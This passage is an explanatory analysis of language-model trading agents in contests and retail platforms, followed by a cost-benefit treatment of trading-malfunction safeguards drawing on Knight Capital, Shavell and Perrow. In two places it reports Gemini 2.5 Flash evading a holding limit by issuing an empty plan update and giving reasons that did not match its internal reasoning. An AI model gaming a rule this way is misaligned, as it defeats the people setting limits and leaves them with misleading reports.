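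Those checks came just over two minutes apart. Even a model that answered in one second would take more than 12,000 times as long as the average race on the London Stock Exchange, so language-model agents can't compete for stale quotes. They have to profit by judging prices better than other traders over minutes, hours or days.

Most of the six did not, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contests:

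| Model | Developer | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | −31% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −57% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | −63% |

Together, the accounts lost 28% of their $60,000, partly because of trading costs. Qwen made only 43 trades all season, but they were large, and by 31 October it had paid $1,565 in fees, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. That was nearly 16% of its starting money. In trial runs before the contest, costs had dominated the results because the models kept taking tiny gains that fees wiped out, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer and larger trades.

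### Eight models in four rounds

The second contest, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked six American technology companies and the Nasdaq 100 index. Each model received $10,000 for each of four parallel rounds, so $320,000 was at stake.

The rounds differed mainly in their instructions. Sina and *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that quotes Nof1's descriptions, explain them as follows:

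| Round | What was different |
|---|---|
| New Baseline | Wider data than in the first season, including news and company fundamentals |
| Monk Mode | Rules that stressed protecting capital and trading less |
| Situational Awareness | Each model saw its ranking and aimed to finish first |
| Max Leverage | Looser limits on leverage |

Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that the whole portfolio lost about a third of its capital. Only six of the 32 runs made money. (SUI Group, which invested in Nof1, says the 32 results come from both seasons, but eight models in four rounds already account for all 32.) Grok 4.20 had the best run, gaining 35% in the round where it could see its rivals' results. It gained 12% across all four rounds.

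In that round, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions, or roughly 11 and 100 trades a day. A firm that swapped one model for the other and changed nothing else could end up running a very different strategy.

### What two weeks can show

Six winners out of 32 is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the models were trading the same few assets over the same two weeks. If each run had an even chance of making money and the runs were unrelated, a result that bad would occur about once in 3,700 contests. If all eight models in a round always won or lost together, the contest would amount to four coin tosses, and four losses in a row happen once in 16 tries. The true probability lies somewhere between these two figures, and fees made each run's chance of profit less than even from the start.

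Rankings are even less reliable. DeepSeek led the first season on 31 October 2025 with a gain of 48%, and would have won if Nof1 had ended the season that day. Over the next three days its account lost nearly 30% of its value. It finished with a gain of 5%, and another model won.

The contests are more useful for showing how the models behave. Each model made roughly 10,000 decisions in 17 days, and some habits were consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never bet on prices falling, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the most confidence, though higher confidence did not seem to go with better results.

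Even these habits may not carry over to another setting. Qwen made 43 trades in the first season and more than 30 times as many in a single run of the second. Sina points out that the contests can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of its instructions, and Nof1 found that trivial changes to the wording of those instructions changed how the models behaved.

Nof1 also found faults unrelated to forecasting. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and stated that order, yet several models read them in reverse and mistook a rising market for a falling one. Listing the oldest prices first fixed the problem. In another test, Nof1 temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from holding its positions more than three times in a row. The model issued a meaningless update to its trading plan, which reset the count, and went back to holding. A loss from the first fault would clearly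 be a malfunction loss. The second is harder to classify because the model followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose.

### A model that already knows the ending

Firms normally test a strategy on many years of past prices before risking money. Any such back-test risks overfitting, but testing a language model also introduces what researchers call look-ahead bias, because the model's training data may include what happened next. For example, a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on accounts of the pandemic crash and the recovery.

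Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory by asking it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

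*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Benhenda, 2026) found that language models can recall exact S&P 500 prices from before their training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examined forecasts by Meta's Llama 3.3 and concluded that part of their apparent accuracy came from memory. The effect disappeared for events after the model's cutoff.

A back-test can also give an agent news from the future. For example, a company might announce good results at 4:05 pm, five minutes after the New York market closes. If the database stores only the date, the back-test may let the agent read the announcement and buy at that day's 4:00 pm price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule gained $32 on every $10,000 traded when the test matched headlines by date, but lost about $7 when the test released headlines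 at the correct minute and traded at the next opening.

Researchers have three main ways round this, and each has a drawback:

- They can use only data from after the cutoff, which leaves a short test. StockBench did this with prices from March to July 2025, and most agents failed to beat simply buying and holding, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).
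- They can hide names and dates, an approach that *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as blindfolding the model. A model may still recognise a famous crash from the shape of the prices.
- They can test live. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days in autumn 2025. Nobody can repeat those days with a newer model.

### Newer models in stricter tests

Wang's study combines several of these methods. It replays three periods of American trading (the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026) with simulated money. Each period is run once with real names and once with aliases. To check for leaks, Wang replaced everything after a chosen day with random prices and headlines, then confirmed that this did not change what the agent saw up to that day.

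The study covers 91 runs of six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Its main question is how much of each return came from skill. An agent whose portfolio moves 1.3 times as much as the market will gain about 13% when the market gains 10%, even with no skill in choosing shares. Alpha is the return left after subtracting such effects. Wang could not distinguish any run's alpha from luck. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad investment styles explained 78% of the return.

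Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same industry on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected by chance. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

The agents followed rules well. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky reduced its shareholdings in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. Wang concludes that people should supply the strategy and let the agent execute it. But the models were small or mid-sized, so a larger one might do better.

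Zhu and colleagues removed everything that could identify a company and let ten models, including one larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, trade Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. According to Klement's summary in *AI cannot pick stocks*, five models beat the index, and the best gained 85% against the index's 37%. After the researchers removed market and style effects, only Claude Opus 4.7 showed any gain from picking shares, and that gain was 0.2% over the whole test.

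The most favourable results come from Rallies Arena, where models traded American shares with $100,000 of virtual money. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* that over six months ChatGPT gained 78% and Grok 61%, while the S&P 500 rose about 13%. Claude and Gemini also beat the index, but Qwen lost 28%. These figures deserve some weight because they cover six months, compared with two weeks for Alpha Arena. They may still reflect luck and bold bets in a rising market. Virtual trading has no real counterparties, and the published returns don't separate skill from exposure. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points.

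Language models have now competed in enough trading contests that some could have won by chance. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests, according to Business Standard. At least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

### What institutions delegate

Large investment firms use language models widely, but mostly for research. Models read news at quantitative funds, draft memos at hedge funds and look for fraud at banks. JPMorgan Chase and Balyasny Asset Management are among the heavy users. Business Standard reports that the motto for trading real money remains "human in the loop". Sina describes a similar division of labour in China, where models extract information and write reports, while quantitative systems and people make trading decisions and control risk.

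The line exists partly because an analyst can ignore a poor memo, but a bad order may trade before anyone reads it. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, also thinks the models are much better at research than at deciding how much each piece of information matters. They mistime trades, choose the wrong size and trade too often.

Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by language models and tests how well they predict company earnings. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. This result is encouraging only if always guessing the more common direction would have been right less often. Even a correct forecast makes no money if the share price already reflects it.

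Public contests may understate what professionals can do with these agents. Jim Moran of Flat Circle expects the same agents to perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog, magis, that results so far were "indistinguishable from random". His post, *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, also argues that anyone who found a profitable method would keep quiet about it. That is a good reason not to treat the public record as complete, but it could also be used to excuse any strategy that has never been shown to work.

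### Retail traders and their agents

Amateurs have been less cautious. The cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Bybit and Kraken and the betting market Polymarket have opened interfaces that help agents place trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*. The broker Robinhood has introduced a similar service, according to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*. These companies earn money when customers trade, so they benefit when an agent trades too often, even if that harms its owner.

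Claims of huge profits help to promote trading agents. One post claimed that an agent had made a 5,860% return on Polymarket within two days. It drew 4.7 million views, but another account, run by an AI agent, later debunked it. Similar posts have led readers to malware.

Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he traded options, then gave it $100,000 of simulated money. It kept choosing large, safe companies, and he repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. Once tuned, it gained about 7% in 30 days, against 4.5% for the S&P 500, but at times it was down by as much as 22%. He also gave it about $30 of real money to bet on Kalshi, another betting market. It did badly on sport and better on the price of bitcoin, but eventually lost all the money he had staked there.

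*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. The researchers run the platforms they studied, so they had a reason to flatter the results, but their findings are mostly unflattering. In the first experiment, people funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency, and each account had an agent built on the same Qwen model. For three weeks in early 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose prices depend largely on jokes and online attention. The median account ended with about 49% of its money, and only 16% of accounts made a profit. Owners together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the median account lost a far larger share of its money than all the accounts combined.

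The platform charged 2.3% on every trade. An account that bought and sold with its entire balance 15 times at unchanged prices would lose half its money to fees. Probably few accounts traded that much, but the fee made it very hard for frequent traders to profit.

The clearest costly error comes from the same company's second platform, where agents traded perpetual futures between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. The agents ignored volatility when they chose their leverage. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by volatility and found that the median leverage was five times in every group. As a result, a typical hourly move changed the value of the owner's stake in the position by about 1.5% in the calmest group and nearly 9% in the most volatile. To keep the risk equal, an agent in the most volatile group would have had to cut its leverage from 5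 to about 0.9.

The exchange liquidates, or forcibly closes, a position when losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. It liquidated 205 positions, or about 3%, which accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Telling the agents to calculate the risk did not help. Agents that stated how far the price could move before liquidation chose the same position sizes as the others, and the exchange liquidated their positions more often. A limit in the software that sends orders would be much more reliable than a warning in the prompt, just as a hard block at Citigroup would have been more reliable than another pop-up.

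### When many agents think alike

A mistake like this is more dangerous if thousands of agents make it at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each independently buy or sell $10,000 of the same share, with equal probability. Their trades mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about $316,000. If all 1,000 use the same model and it leads them all to sell, the imbalance is $10 million. In May 2010, market makers with similar safeguards each had a good reason to stop trading, but they withdrew together and made the fall in prices worse.

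The memecoin experiment offers some evidence of this. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. The average overlap between agents' portfolios also rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the three weeks. Barton and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens two portfolios have in common by the number that appear in either, so two agents that hold four tokens each and share two of them have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33.

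Some of that increase may have come from the game's rules, which regularly eliminated the weakest token and left agents with fewer to choose from. The experiment also had no comparison group of people, who can also rush into the same memecoin. The researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", but they defined a cascade as at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes, a period in which the market averaged about 100 transactions. In 93% of trades, other agents traded in the opposite direction within the same five minutes.

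Using different models would probably reduce the danger but not remove it. Alpha Arena's models behaved very differently under the same instructions, but in Wang's study, all five models that traded more than a few times favoured shares with the most positive news. Agents that read the same news can crowd into the same trades even if different companies built them.

The assets a platform displays also affect which ones agents choose. On Barton and colleagues' second platform, agents saw a short list that included the three cryptocurrencies with the largest gains. They chose the third-ranked one about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list did not show, although the two were otherwise similar. A minor design choice could therefore steer thousands of agents into the same asset, even if each agent used a different model.

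The sums are small for now. The memecoin agents traded about $20 million in three weeks, and nobody has yet shown that language-model agents have moved a major market.

### Who pays when an agent errs

The account's owner bears the loss first. A trading firm can do little to pass on its legal responsibility, because European rules hold it responsible even for an algorithm it bought from someone else. An individual who connects a rented model to a trading platform may have a better case against others, but at least two companies helped produce the trade, and each can blame someone else.

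The platform's operator can say that the owner chose the risk. On Barton and colleagues' second platform, owners set risk tolerance on a scale from one to five, and each step up added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage. The owner can reply that the operator decided which assets the agent saw and let it use the same leverage in volatile markets as in calm ones. The model's developer can argue that a different model would have done no better. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

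It can even be unclear what the owner asked for, because owners of these agents set a trading frequency and also wrote instructions in their own words, and the two sometimes conflicted. In the memecoin experiment, agents generally followed the setting when this happened. On the second platform, insistent wording often overrode the setting, and agents traded far more than it indicated. Owners regarded the settings as commitments, so an owner who chose infrequent trading could reasonably complain, but the platform could point to the owner's written instructions.

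A manager or platform might also argue that the agent decided independently, but Simmons & Simmons doubted that this defence would persuade a court. The evidence on leverage weakens it further, because people's settings explained so much of the risk that agents took. Complete records of prompts, settings and orders would help to settle such disputes, and Nof1 archives them for its contests. The model's stated reasons are less reliable evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash got round the limit on holding, the explanation it entered for the change did not match its internal reasoning.

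## How a firm weighs a malfunction against the gain

The owner of a language-model agent with $10,000 in its account knows roughly how much the agent can lose. But a trading firm has to weigh the profits it earns nearly every day against a malfunction that may never happen, or that may wipe out more than two years of profit in a morning. The usual method is to multiply the malfunction's cost by its probability. This works equally well for fixed-rule systems and learned models, because it depends only on how often a system fails and how much each failure costs.

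### The break-even chance of a disaster

Let *g* be the amount a firm gains each year by automating its trading, *L* the cost of one disastrous malfunction, and *p* the chance of such a malfunction in any year. On average, automation pays if

*g* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *g*/*L*

In its 2011 annual report, Knight Capital Group reported a pre-tax profit of $187.1 million. The malfunction the following year cost it about $460 million. As an illustration, if automation had produced all of that profit, Knight would have broken even on average with a 41% chance of such a malfunction each year (187.1/460), or about one every two and a half years.

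Crediting automation with the whole profit is generous but not absurd. Knight averaged 4.15 million trades a day in American shares in 2011, far more than people could have handled. Its market-making division, which was mostly electronic, earned $256.1 million before tax, while its institutional sales and trading division lost $44.4 million. But the firm could have put its capital to some other use, so the true gain was smaller than the profit. The cost of a disaster can also be larger than the trading loss, as in the last two rows of this table:

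| Yearly gain from automation | Cost of one disaster | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| All pre-tax profit, $187 million | Trading loss, $460 million | 41% |
| Half of pre-tax profit, $94 million | Trading loss, $460 million | 20% |
| All after-tax profit, $115 million | Trading loss after tax plus the accounting cost of the rescue, $673 million | 17% |
| All after-tax profit, $115 million | All shareholders' equity, $1,462 million | 8% |

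Even in the last row, where the disaster destroys the company, automation pays if disasters happen less often than once every 13 years. Few managers would have expected them more often than that, so automating was easy to defend.

A firm can misjudge its own prospects by relying on these averages. A disaster that comes once in 13 years on average may come in the first year, and a firm that fails then never earns the profits of the other 12. A firm may also run out of cash long before it runs out of equity. Knight had $467.6 million in cash at the end of 2011, barely more than the malfunction cost, which helps explain why it needed a rescue within days.

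### What a $200,000 check is worth

Adding a safeguard is a separate decision. Suppose a control costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p* to *q*. Without the control, the firm earns *g* − *p* × *L* on average. With it, the firm earns *g* − *c* − *q* × *L*. The gain from automation, *g*, is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the control pays if

*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

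Suppose that having another technician check every software installation would have cost Knight $200,000 a year. This would have added 0.03% to the $583.8 million that Knight spent on its employees in 2011. Given the $460 million loss, the check would have paid for itself if it had cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.04 percentage points, or one disaster in 2,300 years. The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have averted the failure.

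A firm can therefore be right to automate and still be badly run. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 2%, automation would earn Knight about $178 million a year after allowing for disasters. If the check halved that chance, it would save another $4.6 million a year at a cost of $200,000. A manager who looks only at the $178 million sees a healthy business and may never think about the extra saving.

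Each further control saves less, because it has less risk left to remove. Suppose that Knight could buy a series of checks for $200,000 a year each, and that each one halves the remaining chance:

| Check | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Average saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1% | $4.6 million |
| Second | 1% | 0.5% | $2.3 million |
| Third | 0.5% | 0.25% | $1.15 million |
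| Fourth | 0.25% | 0.125% | $575,000 |
| Fifth | 0.125% | 0.063% | $288,000 |
| Sixth | 0.063% | 0.031% | $144,000 |

The first five checks are worth buying, but the sixth is not. A sensible firm therefore accepts some risk of disaster, and a failure does not by itself prove carelessness. In practice, checks tend to fail together, as when missing price data spoiled several of Citigroup's warnings at once. A second check may therefore remove much less risk than this table assumes.

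A control can cost more than its staff and software, because a firm that reacts slightly later than its rivals loses trades to them. If a new check on each order had slowed Knight enough to lose it 1% of its $704.5 million market-making revenue, the check would have cost about $7 million a year in lost revenue. To justify that, it would have needed to cut the yearly chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. In this case safety conflicts with competition, and a firm might reasonably leave the check out.

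But a second check of an installation happens before any orders arrive, so it slows none of them and at worst delays the launch. Knight's market-making division took in about $2.8 million per trading day in 2011. Postponing the launch by a day would not have closed the whole division, but even if it had, the delay would have been worth the lost revenue if it reduced the chance of a $460 million failure at the launch by 0.6 percentage points.

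### Losses that the owners never pay

The calculation so far is based on the firm paying for the whole disaster. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied injurers that are judgment-proof, meaning they owe more for the harm they cause than they can pay. In his example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 the same as one that creates a liability of $30,000, because either way they lose everything.

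Shavell argues that judgment-proof people take part in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. His example of the first problem is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

To show the second, Shavell writes *x* for the cost of care and *p*(*x*) for the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. An owner who cares only about average results and whose assets *A* are less than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*. An owner with more assets therefore takes more care, and one with few enough assets takes none.

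A firm that could lose only $100 million would save $1 million a year with the first $200,000 check, $500,000 with the second, $250,000 with the third and $125,000 with the fourth. It would stop after three because the fourth would save less than it cost. Its yearly chance of a disaster would then be 0.25%, four times as high as at a firm that had to pay the full $460 million.

The liability rule can change how many checks a firm buys. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if they took too little care, and Shavell finds that this gives some judgment-proof injurers a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a firm has assets of $200 million and the law requires all five worthwhile checks. Under strict liability, the firm would buy four, at a total cost of $1.05 million a year including its average losses.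 Under the negligence rule, it would buy all five, because they cost $1 million a year and it would then owe nothing for any harm. A firm with only $100 million in assets would still stop at three, because its checks and average losses would total $850,000 a year.

A trading firm bears its own malfunction losses much as if it were strictly liable, because it loses the money however good its controls were. Fines under the market access rule work more like the negligence rule, because a firm can avoid them by having reasonable controls.

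Knight's equity covered its loss, but its position could have lost more than the firm could pay. The unwanted shares were worth $6.65 billion, and a loss of about 22% on them would have used up all of Knight's equity. If the fault had kept costing about $10 million a minute, the equity would have run out in less than two and a half hours. Lenders and trading partners would have borne any further losses.

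Judgment-proof firms, which can't pay in full for the harm they might cause, have less reason to buy insurance. If a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. An insurer may require precautions if it can observe them. Otherwise, insurance may make customers less careful.

Shavell (2005) later examined rules that require people to have a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Regulators already make broker-dealers hold net capital, which works in a similar way. Shavell's model describes individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions, though not all, to apply to firms.

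*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions in which judgment-proof firms take too much care rather than too little. If a firm pays for a check and a disaster bankrupts it anyway, its owners lose no more than they would have without the check, so the check effectively costs them slightly less than its price. The difference is tiny for rare disasters. At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, a $200,000 check effectively costs the owners $198,000. The paper also argues that excessive precaution cannot occur when a safeguard only makes accidents smaller, as a kill switch does.

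### Harm to other traders

A firm may ignore harm to others, even harm it could easily pay for, because nobody makes it pay. But much of Knight's loss became other traders' profit, so the net loss to everyone, including Knight, was probably smaller than the firm's own loss.

At Citigroup, the imbalance probably went the other way. The bank lost $48 million, but its sales coincided with a fall of about 4% in an index of European shares, and some investors must have sold near the bottom. If Citigroup had counted only its own loss, a $200,000 safeguard would have needed to cut the yearly chance of such an error by 0.42 percentage points to be worth buying. Adding the later fines of about $92 million lowers that figure to 0.14 points. Fines can thus justify safeguards that a firm would otherwise skip, if the people deciding expect to be fined.

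### Bonuses and rare disasters

The people who decide on a control may also weigh it differently from the firm's owners. In its 2011 report, Knight Capital Group said it paid sales staff mainly a percentage of the revenue they brought in, after certain costs, and gave other employees incentive pay that depended on the firm's profits. This gives staff a good reason to work hard, but a bonus can't fall below zero, however much the firm loses.

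Suppose a trader receives 10% of a desk's profits. Dropping a slow check would add $1 million a year to those profits but raise the yearly chance of a $460 million disaster by one percentage point. The firm would gain $1 million a year but lose an average of $4.6 million. The trader would gain $100,000 a year. If a disaster would cost the trader a job worth $3 million, the added risk would cost the trader an average of only $30,000 a year. The trader would still gain on average from dropping the check unless the job was worth more than $10 million.

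Timing makes the incentive worse. The extra risk has a 95% chance of causing no disaster within five years, and by then the trader has collected five bonuses and may have moved to another firm. Many people recommend holding back part of each bonus for several years. In this example, holding back $2.5 million of earlier bonuses would raise the trader's average yearly cost by only $25,000, to $55,000, still well below the $100,000 gain. Deferred pay works better against frequent losses than against a once-in-a-century disaster, but it is easier to recover than cash already paid, as Two Sigma found with its researcher's bonuses.

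Christian Borch, of Copenhagen Business School, used 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading to compare systems whose rules people define with systems based on machine learning. He concludes that some forms of machine learning worsen principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acts for another person but has different aims or knows more about the work. A trader who wrote a rule can explain its risks to the firm's owners, but with some learned models even the trader doesn't know how or why the system arrived at its rules. The danger is greatest when markets change dramatically.

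Pay could distort the choice in this way, but that does not mean it did at Knight. The SEC's findings do not suggest that anyone skipped a check to earn a larger bonus, and the technician who forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers had nothing to gain by it.

### What a clean record can prove

To use the calculation, a firm needs an estimate of *p*, and it can look first to its own history. If it has never had a disaster, it can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If the chance of a disaster on any day is *d*, the chance of *n* days without one is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *d* gives approximately 3/*n*. After *n* days without a disaster, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the daily chance is below about 3/*n*.

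Virtu's record covered 1,238 trading days. If none of them brought a disaster, the upper limit on the daily chance of one is 3/1,238, or 0.24%. That is one disaster every 413 trading days, or about 1.6 years, and a yearly chance of 46%, which is higher than Knight's most generous break-even chance of 41%. So nearly five years without a disaster would not be enough to show, at this level of confidence, that automation pays for a firm like Knight.

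Smaller risks take far longer to rule out:

| Yearly chance to rule out | Years needed without a disaster |
|---|---|
| 41% | 6 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.04% | about 7,500 |

A risk of roughly the size in the last row would justify a $200,000 check. No firm can measure such a risk from its own history. A hundred similar firms could together collect 300 years of experience in three years, but they would have to report their failures honestly, and firms differ a lot in their software and controls. The sample would also need to include firms that had closed, because only surviving firms can have long clean records.

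The rule of three also assumes that the risk is the same every day, which is rarely true of software. Power Peg's defect did no harm for seven years, or about 1,760 trading days. From that record, the rule would put the daily chance of a disaster below 0.17%, but the defect caused one on the first morning that orders activated it.

A firm can learn more from an afternoon of deliberate tests than from decades of trading without a malfunction. Suppose it sends 300 faulty orders through a copy of its system and the final control blocks all of them. By the same rule, the firm can be 95% confident that the control misses fewer than 1% of such orders. If about 12 faulty orders a year reach that control in normal trading, fewer than one should get through every eight years. This result holds only for the kinds of error the firm thought to test.

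Small failures also help a firm estimate *p*, the probability of a malfunction. Knight's $7.5 million loss in October 2011 and the other erroneous trades at the same desk showed that bad orders could leave the firm. Knight made only narrow repairs, when it could also have revised its estimate of *p*.

### Whether anyone does the calculation

Firms may not weigh the risk of malfunction at all. If Knight had left out the second check because it cost too much, someone there would have had to believe that the check would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by less than one in 2,300. That would have been an odd belief for a firm that had recently lost $7.5 million because of its own test data. More likely, nobody made the comparison, since Knight's reviews never covered the possibility of a fault in its router.

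In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents. Their parts interact in complex ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) apply this theory to trading, drawing on documents, fieldwork at an algorithmic trading firm and 189 interviews with market participants. They argue that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties and are therefore prone to large accidents.

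Knight's failure fits Perrow's theory in several ways. The moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were harmless separately, and engineers trying to help made the fault worse by restoring the old code. The loss also grew too fast for them to find its cause in time. But the theory can make such failures sound more inevitable than they are. One person comparing the eight servers could have prevented this one, and a firm-wide limit would have contained it even if nobody understood how the faults interacted.

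Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. Because those flights had ended safely, the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On her account, nobody has to decide to trade safety for profit, because people stop recognising the signs of danger.

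The idea that staff drift away from an earlier standard fits the Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings, since colleagues on the same desk had seen plenty of pop-ups that turned out not to matter. It fits Knight's 97 e-mails less well, because staff there had never treated those messages as warnings and so had no earlier standard to drift away from.

Two Sigma's case is harder to explain by inattention alone, because its staff knew about the unlocked parameters for more than four years before the firm fixed them. The firm may have judged the danger small and put other work first, which would be a form of weighing the risk, or it may have got used to the weakness because nothing had gone wrong. The SEC's findings are consistent with either explanation.

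The explanations can also combine. Staff have limited time, and a faster connection or a new trading program brings visible profits, whereas checking old code produces nothing anyone would notice. Competition can therefore lead a firm to neglect a risk even if nobody there compares the risk with the gain.

Larger fines should help prevent failures at a firm that does the calculation, because they raise *L*. They do much less at a firm that has never thought about the fault. That firm needs a specific requirement, such as a hard limit on total positions, or different working habits.

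Min and Borch suggest that trading firms borrow habits from high-reliability organisations. These are organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that run dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents. They treat small errors as signs of larger weaknesses and let the people closest to a problem act on it. With these habits, Knight might have investigated the test-data loss as a failure of the whole firm and authorised a technician to disconnect the router without asking permission.

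It is less certain that such habits would work at most trading firms. Unlike an aircraft carrier, a market maker may lose money by pausing, because its customers may go elsewhere. Firms that let researchers in may also be more careful than those that refuse.

### Owners who trade their own money

Many of the fastest trading firms belong to the people who run them. If their software fails, the partners lose their own money, so they have a strong reason to be careful. They also have more say over bonuses than scattered shareholders do, and they can plan beyond this year's profit. In Shavell's terms, a wealthy partnership is far from judgment-proof, so it should want nearly every safeguard that is worth its cost.

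Jane Street, an American market maker that trades mainly with its own capital, earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, or about $157 million per trading day. A loss as large as Knight's would have cost it about three days' revenue. But a safeguard is worth no less to a richer firm. For Jane Street as for Knight, a $200,000 check against a $460 million loss pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by about 0.04 percentage points. A firm that trades more can also lose more.

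A firm with its own money at stake can still miss its weaknesses. Knight's capital was at stake, and its staff believed that its controls were good enough. Ownership gives people a reason to look for gaps, but they also need to know where to look. They can see the risk of a price move on their screens all day, whereas a fault in unused code has no visible effect until the code runs.

### Jane Street's $15 billion month

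Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that this was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. The loss was more than 30 times as large as Knight's, but every published account describes a market loss on positions the firm had chosen to hold, and none mentions a software fault.

One cause of Jane Street's $15 billion loss in July was an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fund had borrowed heavily to buy companies that stood to gain from spending on AI. When those shares fell, its lenders demanded more cash, and it sold much of its portfolio to Citadel. The portfolio fell 67% that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*.

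UDN's *錯押亞股方向和AI基金 華爾街造市商Jane Street 7月慘賠150億美元* reports that the fund's assets shrank from a peak of about $45 billion to about $10 billion. Its holdings covered several industries, including memory chips, data centres and electricity, but all depended on continued growth in AI spending. Jane Street said the fall left its stake in the fund flat for the year but still profitable overall.

Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares outside the AI industry. IBTimes UK reports that the firm's usual hedges failed to protect it because those shares fell gradually. It is not clear which companies it had bought, and UDN warns against assuming it had bet directly on chipmakers such as TSMC or SK Hynix. Jane Street also owned stakes in Anthropic and the data centre company CoreWeave, so several of its investments depended on investors staying optimistic about AI.

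Other investors lost money in the same markets, which supports the view that this was a market loss. South Korea's main share index fell 22% in July, according to The Business Times' *Asia multi-strategy hedge funds see big monthly drawdowns*. Goldman Sachs estimated that Asia's main stock-picking hedge funds lost 15.2% in their worst month on record. Arrowpoint, a Singapore fund that had noticed excessive borrowing and cut its risk beforehand, lost only 2.6%.

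Despite the loss, Jane Street's trading revenue for the year so far was above $40 billion, already more than in all of 2025. If this total includes July, as IBTimes UK states, revenue for the first half of the year must have been more than $55 billion. The firm had reported $16.1 billion for the first quarter, which leaves about $39 billion for the second, nearly as much as in all of 2025. These figures need the same caution as other press reports of trading firms' revenues. IBTimes UK also says that July's revenue was about 25% lower than June's, which cannot be right if July's was negative.

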